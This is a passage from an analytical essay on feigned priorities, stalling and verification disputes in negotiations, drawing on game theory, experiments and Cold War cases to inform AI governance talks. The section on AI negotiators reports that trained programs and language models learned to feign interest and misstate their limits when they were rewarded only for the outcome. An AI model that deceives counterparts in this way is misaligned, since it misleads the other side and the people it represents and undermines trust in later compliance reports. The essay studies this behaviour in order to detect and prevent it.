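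A party that pretends to care about an issue may therefore be acting in self-defence. Sobel's theorem describes equilibria in which both parties lie, but not how the parties would reach them. X needs to know roughly how much Y values B, because claiming a value above 4 would leave X with B.

Pratt and Zeckhauser examine how to get a party to report its preferences honestly. In their example, two people are dividing food and sports equipment. One of them either badly wants both, especially the equipment, or has only a weak interest and prefers the food. If claiming a strong interest earned this person nearly everything, they would always claim it. The remedy is to make the share given for that claim less attractive to a pretender, for instance by including more equipment and less food. This is inefficient, since the two might afterwards prefer to swap some items back. But if they expect to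 renegotiate, a pretender again has a reason to lie. By the same logic, a government that says it cares above all about incident alerts could be offered strict rules on alerts and very little else.

### Experiments with people

Psychologists have studied a similar lie, in which both sides want the same outcome on an issue and one of them hides it. O'Connor and Carnevale (1997), in *A nasty but effective negotiation strategy*, ran a laboratory negotiation that included such an issue. A participant could pretend to want the opposite, then concede and ask for a favour in return. Participants misrepresented the shared issue in 28 per cent of their negotiations. Some stated a false preference, while others kept quiet when the other person offered what they wanted. The tactic was more common among people who cared mainly about their own results, and less common when both sides had realised they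 agreed.

It also led to favourable outcomes. Negotiators' results depended more on how much they aimed for than on how accurately they read the other side.

The liar in this experiment pretends to be reluctant, again to get something in return for a concession that it loses nothing by making. Suppose an incident channel is worth 4 points to each of two governments, and they also have 10 units of something else to divide, worth 1 point each. If both are honest and split the units evenly, each gets 9 points. If one government describes the channel as a sacrifice and receives 2 extra units for accepting it, it gets 11 points and the other gets 7. But if the other government believes this and drops the channel, each gets only 5 points from an even split.

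Gratch, Nazari and Johnson, in *The Misrepresentation Game*, explain why people fall for such lies. Negotiators often assume that whatever is good for the other side is bad for them, so they readily believe an opponent who claims to want the same things they do. In the paper's example, a man and a woman are dividing three apples and three oranges. He values each piece of fruit at $5, while she values each apple at $10 and doesn't want the oranges. If both are honest and aim for equal gains, she takes two apples and he takes everything else, for $20 each. If she claims to like all the fruit equally, it seems fair for her to take the apples and him the oranges, which gives her $30 and him $15. As in the example of X and Y, she gains from lying because of how they divide things. Under the Nash solution, she would have got all three apples by being honest.

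Gratch and colleagues tested this kind of lie on 75 people recruited online. Each participant read a dialogue with an imaginary opponent. Every dialogue ended in the same offer, and only the opponent's statements about its own preferences varied.

| What the opponent said about its preferences | Participants who accepted | Average fairness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed the participant's own priorities | 88% | 3.7 |
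| Told the truth | 58% | 2.8 |
| Said nothing | 56% | 3.0 |

Participants trusted the liar about as much as the honest opponent. The honest opponent did badly because participants could see that it was keeping most of the extra gain. This doesn't show that honesty loses in general, since an honest negotiator could have made a better offer. The participants were also only imagining a negotiation and couldn't question the opponent or make a counteroffer.

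In a simulation, Gratch and colleagues compared lying with honesty for all 14,400 combinations of rankings that two bargainers could have over five issues. Lying never lowered the liar's score when the liar already knew the other side's ranking. When the liar had to ask about the ranking, honesty sometimes scored higher, because a bargainer who claims early on to love apples, and then learns that the other side doesn't want them either, has to take the apples or admit the lie. Governments discussing AI know each other's priorities only roughly, so one that feigns interest in an issue runs the same risk.

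Proposing the reverse deal is a simple defence. In the fruit example, the man can offer to take all the apples and leave the woman all the oranges. If she really liked all fruit equally, she wouldn't mind. Suppose X claims that B is worth 4 points to it and offers to give it up for 7 units of A. Y can offer to take the 7 units of A itself and leave X with B and the other 3 units. Y gets 7 points from either deal, and so does X if its claim is true. If X is pretending and B is worth nothing to it, it gets only 3 points from the reverse deal, so it has a reason to refuse. This test is less reliable in diplomacy, because a government may have other reasons to refuse the reverse deal, such as a promise to its legislature.

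Asking directly is only a partial defence. In *Curtailing Deception*, Schweitzer and Croson (1999) ran one study with 80 participants and another with 74 pairs. They found that direct questions reduced deception overall, particularly lies of omission, but may have increased outright lies. A diplomat who asks whether a term really matters may therefore get a false answer instead of a misleading silence, but can later hold that answer against the liar.

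Suspicion can also make negotiators less honest. Mason, Wiley and Ames, in *From belief to deceit*, asked American business students how many of their classmates saw negotiation as a game in which deception is natural. On average they guessed a third, but fewer than a fifth of the students held that view. Chinese students and Turkish executives were also too pessimistic about their peers. In further studies, negotiators who expected others to approve of deception were more deceptive themselves, whether bargaining over one issue or several, and changing their expectations changed how they behaved. A government that warns its diplomats that other states may invent priorities may therefore encourage them to do the same.

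None of these later experiments repeats O'Connor and Carnevale's. The figure of 28 per cent is reasonable evidence that ordinary people use the tactic without prompting, but weak evidence of how often professional diplomats use it.

### Programs that learn to bargain

A program can learn this tactic without anyone teaching it. In an early example, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues at Facebook's AI laboratory trained a small neural network to negotiate in English (*Deal or No Deal?*, 2017). Two bargainers had to divide five to seven items, which were books, hats and balls. Each had private values for the items, totaling 10 points, and both scored nothing if they failed to agree.

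Lewis and colleagues first collected 5,808 negotiations between people and trained the network to imitate them. It wrote fluently but compromised too readily. They then had it negotiate against a fixed copy of itself and rewarded it for high scores. They also added a planning step in which the network drafted 10 candidates for each message, simulated five ways the conversation might continue after each one, and sent the candidate with the best expected score.

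In one dialogue, two hats were worth 5 points each to the program and everything else was worth nothing. The program first offered the human the only ball in exchange for all the other items, including four books. When the human refused, it asked for just the hats and let the human have the rest. The program scored 10 points and the human 6.

Lewis and colleagues found "numerous cases" of such feigned interest but gave no count. They didn't test whether the program would have done just as well by asking for the hats from the start. In this dialogue, the program never said the books were valuable, so its first message could be read as ordinary overreaching. The effect on the human would be much the same under either reading, since giving up the books looked like a concession.

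| Version of the program | Its average score against people | People's average score | Negotiations that ended in a deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 4.7 | 5.8 | 77% |
| With practice | 4.3 | 5.0 | 67% |
| With planning | 5.2 | 5.4 | 72% |
| With practice and planning | 4.6 | 4.2 | 57% |

The version with both practice and planning was the only one to outscore its human partners. It still did no better than the version that only imitated people, because it so often failed to reach a deal. Against that imitation version, it had won by 8.3 points to 4.2 and reached a deal 94 per cent of the time. People often chose to get nothing rather than give in to an opponent that kept repeating its demands, and the simulated partner had not prepared the program for this.

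Modern language models mislead without special training. In a May 2026 haggling experiment, Miceli-Barone and colleagues had each model they tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, negotiate 320 times against a copy of itself. Negotiations lasted up to six rounds. In each round, both sides sent a message and named a price at the same time, and they traded at the midpoint once the buyer's price was at least as high as the seller's. A separate model that could see both sides' true limits scored their honesty. A score of 2 out of 4 meant that a bargainer withheld information without lying.

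Honesty was low even when neither side knew the other's limit, with average scores of about 1.0 to 1.8. In one case, a Claude Opus 4.7 seller overstated its lowest acceptable price by about $1. The dishonesty rarely prevented a deal, and at least 97 per cent of negotiations ended in one under every condition. Lewis and colleagues' toughest program reached deals with people much less often, perhaps partly because a person is more likely than a copy of the same model to walk away from a stubborn opponent.

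Miceli-Barone and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, rewarding it for its share of the gains. A trained buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45 per cent of the total gain available, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. A trained seller moved the price in its favour by 35 to 47 per cent of that gain, and its honesty score fell by up to 0.72. In one version of the seller training, the average price was higher than the goods were worth to the buyer, so the untrained buyer would have done better to walk away.

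Training one model to play both roles against itself moved prices in the seller's favour, led to fewer deals, and reduced the two sides' combined gains by up to 14 per cent of what was available.

These models bargained over a single price, so they had no second issue in which to feign interest. Lewis and colleagues' program bargained over several issues but had only a basic command of language. Together, the two studies make it likely that a capable AI negotiator would pretend to care about some issues in talks with many terms if its training rewarded only the outcome, though neither study tests this directly.

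### Delegating the talks to AI

A government or company that lets AI negotiate for it may get a dishonest negotiator without asking for one. Lewis and colleagues, and later Miceli-Barone and colleagues, rewarded AI negotiators only for good deals, and the negotiators became deceptive. Such dishonesty is a particular problem in talks about AI safety, where each side will later have to rely on the other's reports about incidents and compliance. A small gain from an invented priority is unlikely to be worth the trust lost if the other side finds out. Miceli-Barone and colleagues recommend designing rewards carefully, having a third party enforce honesty constraints, or explicitly training negotiators against deception before deploying them.

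The party that deploys an AI negotiator is well placed to catch its lies. It knows its own priorities and reservation value, so it can check every claim the negotiator makes against them, which the other side can't do. Checking the wording alone wouldn't be enough. After Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a model against itself, its messages were as bland as before, but its offers went beyond what the other side could profitably accept.

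If an AI negotiator exaggerates its interest in a term and the other side agrees to it, its government may be left with a concession it doesn't want, as X was with B. Officials should therefore judge a draft agreement by their real priorities, not by how many of the negotiator's stated demands it meets.

AI negotiators may also be easy to fool. In Miceli-Barone and colleagues' study, models that didn't know the other side's limit tended to trust what an informed opponent told them. Training a buyer for profit made it slightly more trusting when neither side knew the other's limit. Such a negotiator might well give something up for a false concession, so it would be sensible to have it propose the reverse deal before making any trade for a concession. It would also be sensible to test it against experienced human negotiators, since Lewis and colleagues' program did far better against a simulated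 partner than against people.

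## Negotiating to gain time, information or an audience

A party that invents a priority usually still wants a deal. Others negotiate without wanting one, at least for the time being, because the talks themselves are useful to them. Fred Iklé, an American strategist, called such benefits side effects in *How Nations Negotiate* (1964). He defined negotiation as putting forward explicit proposals "ostensibly for the purpose of reaching agreement", a wording that Jeong, in *International Negotiation*, quotes as a classic. Iklé discussed six side effects:

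- **Contact:** Governments keep a conference going so that they have a channel open in a crisis.
- **A substitute for violence:** It is harder to justify an attack while talks continue.
- **Intelligence:** Proposals and questions give away what the other side wants and fears, and an inspection would give away more.
- **Deception:** Talks can hide preparations or buy time for them.
- **Propaganda:** A conference gives a government a platform and makes it look reasonable.
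- **Third parties:** Allies and neutral states may change their behaviour because talks are under way.

The first two can benefit both sides, and a party that sincerely wants a deal may welcome any of the six. A staller differs in that it would refuse any terms it could realistically get at the moment.

Iklé thought governments seldom dare to refuse talks, because the audiences they care about judge superficially. The political scientist Eric Min quotes him in *Words of War* as writing that governments seeking public approval "value the act of negotiating as the Pharisee values prayer". Min gives an example from the first Arab-Israeli war. In late October 1948, Israel was gaining ground, yet its diplomats helped to draft a United Nations resolution that told both sides to pull back and negotiate. They correctly expected the Arab states to reject it and take the blame. Likewise, people who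 suspect that an AI company calls for restraint with its share listing in mind think it is playing to an audience.

### When stalling pays

*False Negotiations* (Glozman, Barak-Corren and Yaniv, 2015) examines parties that negotiate with no intention of agreeing. Such a party expects its position to improve, so its outside option is already better than any deal on offer, but it may lose that option if the talks end. In one example, a company dislikes the demands of a regulator who will soon leave office and expects the successor to be more lenient. If the company walks out now, the regulator may push for harsher legislation or strike a deal with a competitor, so the company keeps talking and avoids agreeing.

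Stalling is worthwhile as long as the net gain from another month of talks exceeds the expected loss from being found out. Suppose a staller gains 5 units for every month in which the other side holds back, and loses 1 unit a month in staff time and small concessions. Each month there is also a 5 per cent chance that the other side finds out, which would end the talks and make the staller lose 40 units through sanctions and damaged trust. Another month of talks brings a net gain of 4 units against an expected loss of 0.05 × 40 = 2 units, so the staller carries on. It would stop if the monthly risk of exposure rose above 10 per cent.

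Stalling for another month is generally worthwhile when g − c > hL, where g is the monthly gain from the other side's restraint, c is the monthly loss from talking, h is the monthly chance of exposure and L is the loss from exposure. If the chance of exposure is 5 per cent every month, exposure comes after 20 months on average. By then the staller has gained 80 units, and it loses only 40 when it is caught.

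The gain g is zero if nobody holds back during the talks. Two governments that keep racing while they discuss an AI pause therefore have little reason to drag out the discussion, unless one is also postponing something else, such as new export controls. The incentive is much stronger if the leader stops before negotiating, because a developer six months behind could then catch up during six months of talks.

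### What a missed deadline reveals

Suppose a government thinks its counterpart is equally likely to be sincere or stalling, and the two have set deadlines for exchanging drafts. A sincere party misses 30 per cent of deadlines, because ministries are slow and legislatures interfere. A staller misses 90 per cent and meets the rest to appear sincere.

Of 100 such counterparts, 50 are sincere and 50 are stalling. The first deadline is missed by 15 of the sincere parties and 45 of the stallers. Only 15 of those 60 are sincere, so a government whose counterpart misses the deadline should lower its estimate of the chance that the counterpart is sincere from 50 to 25 per cent. At the second deadline, 30 per cent of the 15 and 90 per cent of the 45 miss again, which leaves 4.5 sincere parties and 40.5 stallers and lowers the estimate to 10 per cent.

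| Counterpart's record | Chance that it is sincere |
|---|---|
| No deadline yet | 50% |
| Missed one | 25% |
| Missed two | 10% |
| Missed one, then met one | 70% |
| Met one | 87.5% |

Meeting a single deadline after missing one raises the estimated chance that a counterpart is sincere from 25 to 70 per cent, so a staller gains a lot from an occasional gesture. Suppose the government loses 4 units by holding back for another month, and gains 12 units from a month of talks with a sincere counterpart but nothing from a month with a staller. It should then keep talking as long as it puts the chance of sincerity above a third. One missed deadline would therefore be enough to end the talks, unless the staller followed it with a well-timed gesture.

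A clever staller would therefore meet more than 10 per cent of its deadlines, starting with the easy ones. The government learns little when the other side meets a deadline for a statement of principles, since anyone can do so. The arithmetic also holds only if each miss has a separate cause. If the same slow ministry caused two misses, the second should lower the government's belief that the other side is sincere by less than the first did.

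### How stallers behave

To study how people stall, Glozman and colleagues paired 38 students in a simulated negotiation. One student in each pair played a high-tech company that wanted a permit and a $400 million grant to expand a plant. The other played a government agency that wanted to pay less and have the company hire local workers. The pairs negotiated by instant message in three 20-minute sessions over a week.

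In nine of the 19 pairs, the company's player also learned that the official across the table would soon retire and be replaced by someone more accommodating. These players did best by avoiding an agreement and worst if the government walked out. Nobody told them how to behave. Two of these nine pairs reached an agreement, compared with nine of the ten pairs in which the company was sincere.

| | Stalling companies | Sincere companies |
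|---|---|---|
| Average time to reply | 33 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Negotiating time before first concrete offer | 27 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Made that offer without being asked | 33% | 89% |
| Messages about the actual terms | 8.0 | 16.6 |
| Mentions of outside constraints | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Statements in favour of cooperation | 5.4 | 2.2 |
| Sent a representative with no power to sign | 4 of 9 | 0 of 10 |
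| Average final grant request | $333 million | $231 million |

The stallers talked more about cooperation and less about the grant. They cited demands from superiors, investors and shareholders that were not in their instructions. When the other side asked for extra contact between sessions, they always agreed to exchange emails but never to a live chat, which would have given them less control over the pace.

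The stallers' partners did not detect the stalling. Partners afterwards rated how much the company had wanted no agreement at all, on a scale from 1 to 5, and gave stallers an average of 2.2 and sincere companies 2.0. They did rate stallers worse on all 14 measures of the impression the company made, such as how frustrating or inflexible it was. Glozman and colleagues suggest that people mistake a staller for an ordinary tough bargainer because sincere negotiators also mix friendliness with pressure.

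The experiment was small, and the differences in reply time, timing of the first offer and final request would not be significant on the usual two-sided test. The difference in who made an offer unprompted is better supported. If those rates held elsewhere, an observer who initially put the chance of sincerity at 50 per cent should lower it to about 14 per cent after seeing a party wait to be asked for its first offer. Glozman and colleagues recommend watching for several signs together rather than relying on any one. For AI talks, the results suggest giving little weight to speeches about shared responsibility and more to whether a government volunteers a number, such as how many inspectors it would admit.

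### Talks during wars

Students in a simulation have little at stake. For *Words of War*, Min compiled daily records of fighting and negotiation in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, using several hundred primary documents, reference works and periodicals. The warring states tried to negotiate 189 times, and only about a quarter of these attempts led directly to the end of the fighting.

Min argues that when states at war negotiate insincerely, they do so mainly to deflect blame and to regroup their forces. He expects such talks when outsiders are pressing for peace and the fighting has not yet shown who will win. A state that asks for talks without outside pressure looks weak, so it seldom asks unless it wants to settle. Outside pressure lets it say that it is only respecting the wishes of others. Once one side is clearly winning, the loser has little left to regroup and more reason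 to accept bad terms before they get worse.

The record since 1945 fits the first part of this argument. In *Talking While Fighting* (2020), Min found that states have negotiated more often during wars since then, but that their talks are a much less reliable sign that the war is about to end. He attributes this to greater international pressure for peace, arising especially from nuclear weapons and alliances.

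The evidence for regrouping comes from the battlefield. Min found about 30 per cent fewer battles during talks. He then compared the 60 days before and the 60 days after each of 143 negotiations that failed to end a war. After failed talks, the fighting became more one-sided and tended to shift in favour of the state that had been attacked. Results also moved closer to what the two sides' material strength would have predicted. Min argues that an attacker begins with a head start, and that the pause gives the attacked state time to mobilise. The shift was largest after the first failed round, and it disappeared when he assigned talks to random dates instead.

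These figures show that failed talks often helped one side, but not that this side had planned it. A state may negotiate in good faith, fail, and still benefit from the pause. States also choose when to talk, and one that expects reinforcements next month may have a reason to talk now and also do better afterwards. Random dates don't rule this out. Talks that the warring states arranged themselves were associated with 43 per cent fewer battles, while talks arranged by outsiders were associated with only 6 per cent fewer. Min regards talks arranged by outsiders as more often hollow, yet they gave the parties less of a lull in which to regroup. Outside pressure may therefore lead states to negotiate for appearances more than to gain time.

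Motives are easier to see in individual wars. In the Falklands War of 1982, Argentina and Britain negotiated through American and then United Nations mediators while a British force sailed south. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, later wrote of "an almost intolerable pressure to negotiate for the sake of negotiation". Britain gained weeks that it needed anyway for the voyage, and could say it had tried diplomacy first.

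A government's sincerity can also change from one round of talks to the next. During the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, envoys met secretly in July 1919 to look for a compromise. When the two sides met again in Minsk in August 1920, during the battle for Warsaw, each wanted to see who would win and made demands it expected the other to refuse. They signed a peace protocol that October, after Poland had won the battle. A government may therefore be sincere now even if it stalled last year, or may stall despite a good record.

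### Force reductions in Europe, 1973 to 1989

Governments can also use talks as a reason to do nothing at home. In May 1971, Mike Mansfield, the Democratic leader in the United States Senate, proposed halving the American force of about 300,000 in Europe. The Nixon administration replied that America should not cut its forces for nothing when it could get Soviet cuts in return. NATO had been suggesting mutual reductions since 1968. Days before the vote, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev publicly invited the West to begin talks, and the Senate rejected Mansfield's amendment by 61 votes to 36. The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions talks opened in Vienna in October 1973 and closed in February 1989 without an agreement.

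Min treats this episode as a case of insincerity on both sides. He says that Washington proposed negotiations to stop its allies from cutting their own forces, that both superpowers encouraged the talks in the hope that they would languish, and that NATO members largely maintained their military spending throughout. He places these events in the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, but the bargaining over troop numbers took place in parallel talks in Vienna. The timing supports his view of Washington, since the prospect of talks helped to defeat Mansfield's proposal more than two years before they began.

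Soviet conduct is harder to explain this way. If Moscow's main aim had been to get American troops out of Europe, Brezhnev would have done better to wait until after the vote. Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, later blamed the timing on inflexible Soviet policymaking. Moscow also sought a side effect of its own, the European security conference, which Western governments had linked to talks on troops.

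Both sides also made offers that would have been risky for a party that wanted no deal. In 1975, NATO offered to withdraw 1,000 American nuclear warheads as part of an exchange. In 1978, the Warsaw Pact accepted the Western principle of equal ceilings. The remaining dispute was over how many troops the Pact already had. Western estimates exceeded the Pact's own figures by more than 150,000, so the two sides disagreed about how many soldiers the Pact would have to withdraw to reach the ceiling. Sincere negotiators could easily have become stuck on this.

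After Mikhail Gorbachev changed Soviet policy, new talks began in March 1989 and produced a treaty on conventional forces in 20 months. This suggests that the earlier obstacle was what the governments wanted, not only the difficulty of counting forces. There is good evidence that Washington entered the earlier Vienna talks largely to keep its troops in Europe, but much weaker evidence that it would have turned down a favourable agreement. A government facing calls to restrain its AI companies could use the same argument, that restraint is too valuable to give away while a rival is still negotiating.

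### Iran and three European governments, 2003 to 2005

In October 2003, Iran was under pressure over nuclear work it had concealed from international inspectors. Britain, France and Germany offered to negotiate, and Iran agreed to suspend uranium enrichment and accept more intrusive inspections. The parties disagreed about what the suspension covered, and Iran kept working at its Isfahan plant, which converts uranium into the gas that centrifuges enrich. A second agreement, in November 2004, halted conversion as well. Iran resumed conversion in August 2005 and enrichment early the next year.

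The best evidence of stalling comes from Hassan Rouhani, who led Iran's nuclear negotiators and later became president. He told fellow officials that Iran had been installing equipment at Isfahan while it talked to the Europeans, and that "by creating a calm environment, we were able to complete the work on Isfahan". Glozman and colleagues quote this remark and also see warning signs in Iran's later nuclear talks, such as formal discussion without substance and apparently invented constraints. They measured such signs in their experiment but not in the Iranian talks, so this evidence is weaker than the quotation.

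Rouhani had a motive to exaggerate how much he had deceived the Europeans, because hardliners at home accused him of giving away too much. Iran's restraint was also partly real. International inspectors monitored the suspension of enrichment, and for about two years they had wider access than Iran's basic obligations required. In March 2005, Iran proposed resuming enrichment in stages, beginning with a few thousand centrifuges under monitoring, but the Europeans wanted it to give up enrichment for good. They also hoped that the talks themselves would make another American war in the region less likely.

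There may have been no terms that both sides preferred to no agreement. The 2015 accord, which Rouhani's government concluded with six powers, limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief but let it keep some enrichment. The accord was much closer to Iran's 2005 proposal than to Europe's, so Iran's proposal may have been sincere. Most plausibly, Iran would have signed an agreement on its own terms and used the time while it waited for them. Iran was probably both sincere and stalling, whereas in the deadline example a party had to be one or the other.

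### Why sincere parties also delay

In *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon offered a general explanation for why talks between sincere parties can be slow. In his model, states first bargain over which agreement to adopt, then enforce it themselves by threatening to stop cooperating if the other side cheats. The threat works best when both sides care about the future, but the more they care about it, the more the terms matter to them, so they hold out longer for better ones.

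In a simplified example, two governments prefer different versions of an agreement, but both would rather have either version than none. Each government gains 1 unit a month more from its preferred version than from the other, and loses 1 unit for each month without an agreement. If the agreement will last 12 months, getting the preferred version is worth an extra 12 units. Holding out for another month is then worthwhile if the other side has at least a 1 in 12 chance of giving in during that month.

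In equilibrium, each side has about a 1 in 12 chance of giving in each month. If the other side were more likely to give in, waiting would always be better, and if it were less likely, waiting would be pointless. At that rate, the average wait is about six months. If the agreement will last 120 months, the monthly chance falls to 1 in 120 and the average wait rises to about five years. Neither government has lied about wanting the agreement, and neither gains from the delay itself.

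This makes missed deadlines weaker evidence of stalling. If sincere parties that are holding out for better terms miss 60 per cent of deadlines instead of 30, the probability that a party is sincere falls from 50 to 40 per cent after one miss and to 31 per cent after two. If they miss as many as stallers do, missed deadlines can't be used to tell the two apart. Fearon's argument applies quite well to both historical cases, since troop ceilings in Europe and a ban on Iranian enrichment would have bound the parties for decades. But how a party uses the time is better evidence than how much time it takes, because the argument doesn't explain why Iran was fitting out Isfahan in the meantime, or why the Nixon administration found the prospect of talks so useful in the Senate.

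A durable AI pause should, by the same logic, take much longer to negotiate than an incident hotline, even between governments that both want it. But governments may also lose more by waiting for a pause. If each government lost 5 units instead of 1 for every month without an agreement, the average wait for the 120-month agreement would fall from five years to one. A government that calls the AI race an immediate danger is in effect saying that it loses a lot by waiting. If it then holds out for years over secondary terms, it probably doesn't believe its own warnings, or doesn't want the agreement.

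## Using verification as leverage

When a single term holds up an arms agreement, it is often inspection. A party that only wants better terms, or wants no agreement at all, can exploit this by demanding inspections, seeking concessions in return for accepting them, or refusing them on grounds of secrecy.

### Demanding what the other side will refuse

The talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in the 1980s show how a government can make demands it expects the other side to refuse, and how this tactic can go wrong.

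The talks began with an offer that some American officials hoped would fail. In November 1981, President Reagan announced the "zero option", under which the United States would cancel its planned deployment of cruise and Pershing missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union scrapped its own intermediate-range missiles. *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*, by the historian Wittner, collects officials' later comments on the offer. Thomas Graham, who worked on arms control, called it "a formula for stalemate" that would let the deployments go ahead. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who promoted the idea, said Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was wary at first because he feared that Moscow would accept. The directive that made the zero option American policy gave negotiators no fallback position.

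The offer also had an audience in Western Europe, where crowds were protesting the new missiles. A State Department official told a peace activist that the administration had got the idea from the protesters' banners.

Wittner notes elsewhere that other officials denied anyone had designed the offer to fail. Reagan himself may have meant it. In 1987, when Weinberger wanted to keep some of the missiles with conventional warheads, Reagan overruled him, according to records published by the National Security Archive (2019). A president can therefore be sincere in making an offer even if the officials who drafted it were not.

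The American demands for inspection had a similar history. A writer in The Foreign Service Journal (2012) recalls that parts of the Reagan administration wanted no agreement and argued for "anytime anywhere" inspections because they were unrealistic. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) dates the proposal for these inspections to the first round of talks, between 1980 and 1983. The United States made a similar proposal in March 1987.

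A government using this tactic bets that the other side will refuse its demand. Suppose a government that wants no agreement gains 2 units of public credit if the other side refuses, but loses 10 if it accepts, because the government must then either admit inspectors itself or withdraw its own proposal. The demand is worth making only if the chance of refusal is above 10 in 12, or about 83 per cent. For decades, the Soviet Union's dislike of inspectors made this a fairly safe bet.

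In April 1987, Mikhail Gorbachev offered George Shultz, the American secretary of state, more thorough verification than the United States was prepared for. That summer, his foreign minister proposed very strict inspections of missile sites and factories. Time reported that the FBI, the CIA and some NATO allies then resisted the American inspection proposal because they feared the Soviets might agree to it. A Pentagon official said the thought of Soviet inspectors in an American missile plant "drove our people up the wall". In late August, American negotiators narrowed their demand for short-notice inspections to a few facilities.

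The White House's explanation was that Moscow had just agreed to give up these missiles worldwide, and a complete ban would leave no factories or launch sites in operation to inspect. This was a real reason to ask for less inspection, but it doesn't explain why American agencies began to worry about inspections only when they became likely. The final treaty still had unusually intrusive inspections, and Brookings (2016) reports that the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles under it.

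Gorbachev may have been bluffing too. According to the National Security Archive, the Soviet officials who drafted his 1986 plan to abolish nuclear weapons thought the United States would almost certainly reject it and expected to score propaganda points. But there is evidence that he was sincere about inspections. Coe and Vaynman cite memoirs and Politburo records in which Soviet leaders conclude that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence.

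Accepting a suspicious demand is therefore a good way to test it, provided that the party accepting it can live with the result.

### Twenty inspections, or seven, or three

The inspection dispute in the nuclear test ban talks is harder to interpret. In March 1958, the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. A moratorium began after seven months of hurried tests and lasted until the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists three problems that hindered the talks: doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing, and each side's wish to win over public opinion.

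The technical problem was real. According to the LBJ Library's *Comprehensive Test Ban* (2025), a declassified official history, American officials believed that seismic signals alone could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so they wanted to inspect a limited number of suspicious sites each year. The Soviet government claimed that each country's own instruments were enough. A chronology in Time shows how the two sides' positions changed.

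| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 inspections | 3 |
| November 1961 | Still wants inspections | None, because the West would send "NATO spies" |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |

The difference between three and seven inspections could have mattered, even though the numbers are close enough to make the disagreement look like an excuse. Suppose instruments recorded 50 suspicious tremors a year, five of which were secret tests. If inspectors picked sites at random and recognised any test site they visited, three inspections would have a 28 per cent chance of finding at least one test, compared with 55 per cent for seven inspections and 93 per cent for 20.

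A compromise at five inspections would have given a 42 per cent chance. In *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for Science and Technology*, Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, reported that Washington had considered five or six but saw no sign that Moscow would agree. He wasn't sure whether the Soviet Union wanted a test ban at all. The Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII* also describes disagreement within the Kennedy administration over how many inspections were necessary.

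In July 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev indicated that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Western governments had long favoured this as an alternative to a complete ban. Talks opened in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed a treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an oral history archive of American diplomacy.

If either side had been using inspections as an excuse to avoid any ban, it would have needed a new excuse at that point, and neither produced one. Both governments therefore probably wanted the limited ban, but it is less clear that they wanted the complete one. Both continued to test underground, so the deadlock over inspections may have suited weapons designers in both countries.

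### Selling restraint

A government can also demand concessions in return for accepting limits and inspections. How much it can get depends on what it would do without a deal. The political scientist William Spaniel (2019), in *The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements*, examines whether states can use concessions to persuade each other to give up nuclear programmes, and whether such agreements can last. In his model, one state repeatedly makes offers to another, which can either accept or pay to build weapons that would earn it better offers later. The first state can go to war to stop the second from building them.

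The example below uses invented numbers and spreads the cost of building weapons over the years. States A and B divide 100 units of benefits every year. B has no nuclear weapons and can insist on 30 units, which is what it would get by fighting. With nuclear weapons, it could insist on 50, but building them would cost the equivalent of 10 units a year, leaving B with 40.

A can therefore keep B from arming by offering it 40 units a year. A keeps 60 units, more than the 50 it would keep if B armed. B gets 10 extra units a year because it could build weapons, even though it never does. The deal can last without trust, because B gains nothing by taking the payments and then arming, and A knows B will arm if the payments stop.

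B can't always charge for its restraint. In the table, A would get 45 units a year by attacking before B is armed.

| What B could demand once armed | Yearly cost of arming | Outcome | B gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | A pays B not to arm | 40 |
| 50 | 25 | Arming would cost B more than it gained, so A pays nothing extra | 30 |
| 60 | 10 | A would rather attack than let B arm, so B doesn't try | 30 |

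*Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, names Libya, South Korea and Australia as cases where such agreements succeeded. It also explains why B might not want weapons to be too cheap. If arming cost almost nothing, A would have to give B nearly as much as an armed B could demand, and would lose interest in a deal. The model assumes that B can't build weapons in secret.

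B gains by exaggerating its readiness to arm if its threat would otherwise be empty. Suppose arming would cost B 25 units a year. If B convinces A that the cost is only 10, B gets 40 units instead of 30. This is feigned reluctance, since B is pretending that its outside option is better than it is. But if B exaggerates so much that A believes B's weapons would let it demand 60 units, A has a reason to attack.

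Bluffing of this kind can also cause real arms races. Suppose A thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that arming would cost B 10 units a year, and a 60 per cent chance that it would cost 25. If A pays B 40 units, it keeps 60 for certain. If it offers only 30, it keeps 70 when B is bluffing and 50 when B arms, for an average of 62. A therefore offers 30, and B arms if its threat was real. Stanford FSI's *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, a summary of Spaniel's work, describes the same problem, in which a government unsure of its rival's ability to build nuclear weapons may do best with an offer that risks letting it build them.

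According to the summary, a state can also benefit when its own weapons programme becomes more expensive. If export controls in the example raise the cost of arming by 5 units, to either 15 or 30, A can now prevent arming by paying 35 units. A then keeps 65 units instead of an average of 62, and B gets 35 for certain instead of an average of 34, though a B that was truly ready to arm does worse than before.

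### Paying with chips

In AI talks, the equivalent of building weapons is racing, and access to chips is an obvious inducement to offer. MIRI, the research institute that published the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, proposes giving members access to supervised computing clusters for beneficial uses and denying advanced chips to non-members. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes a scheme in which companies that rent out computing power would check that a developer had reported a large training run before providing the computing power for it. These companies could also serve only certified developers from participating countries.

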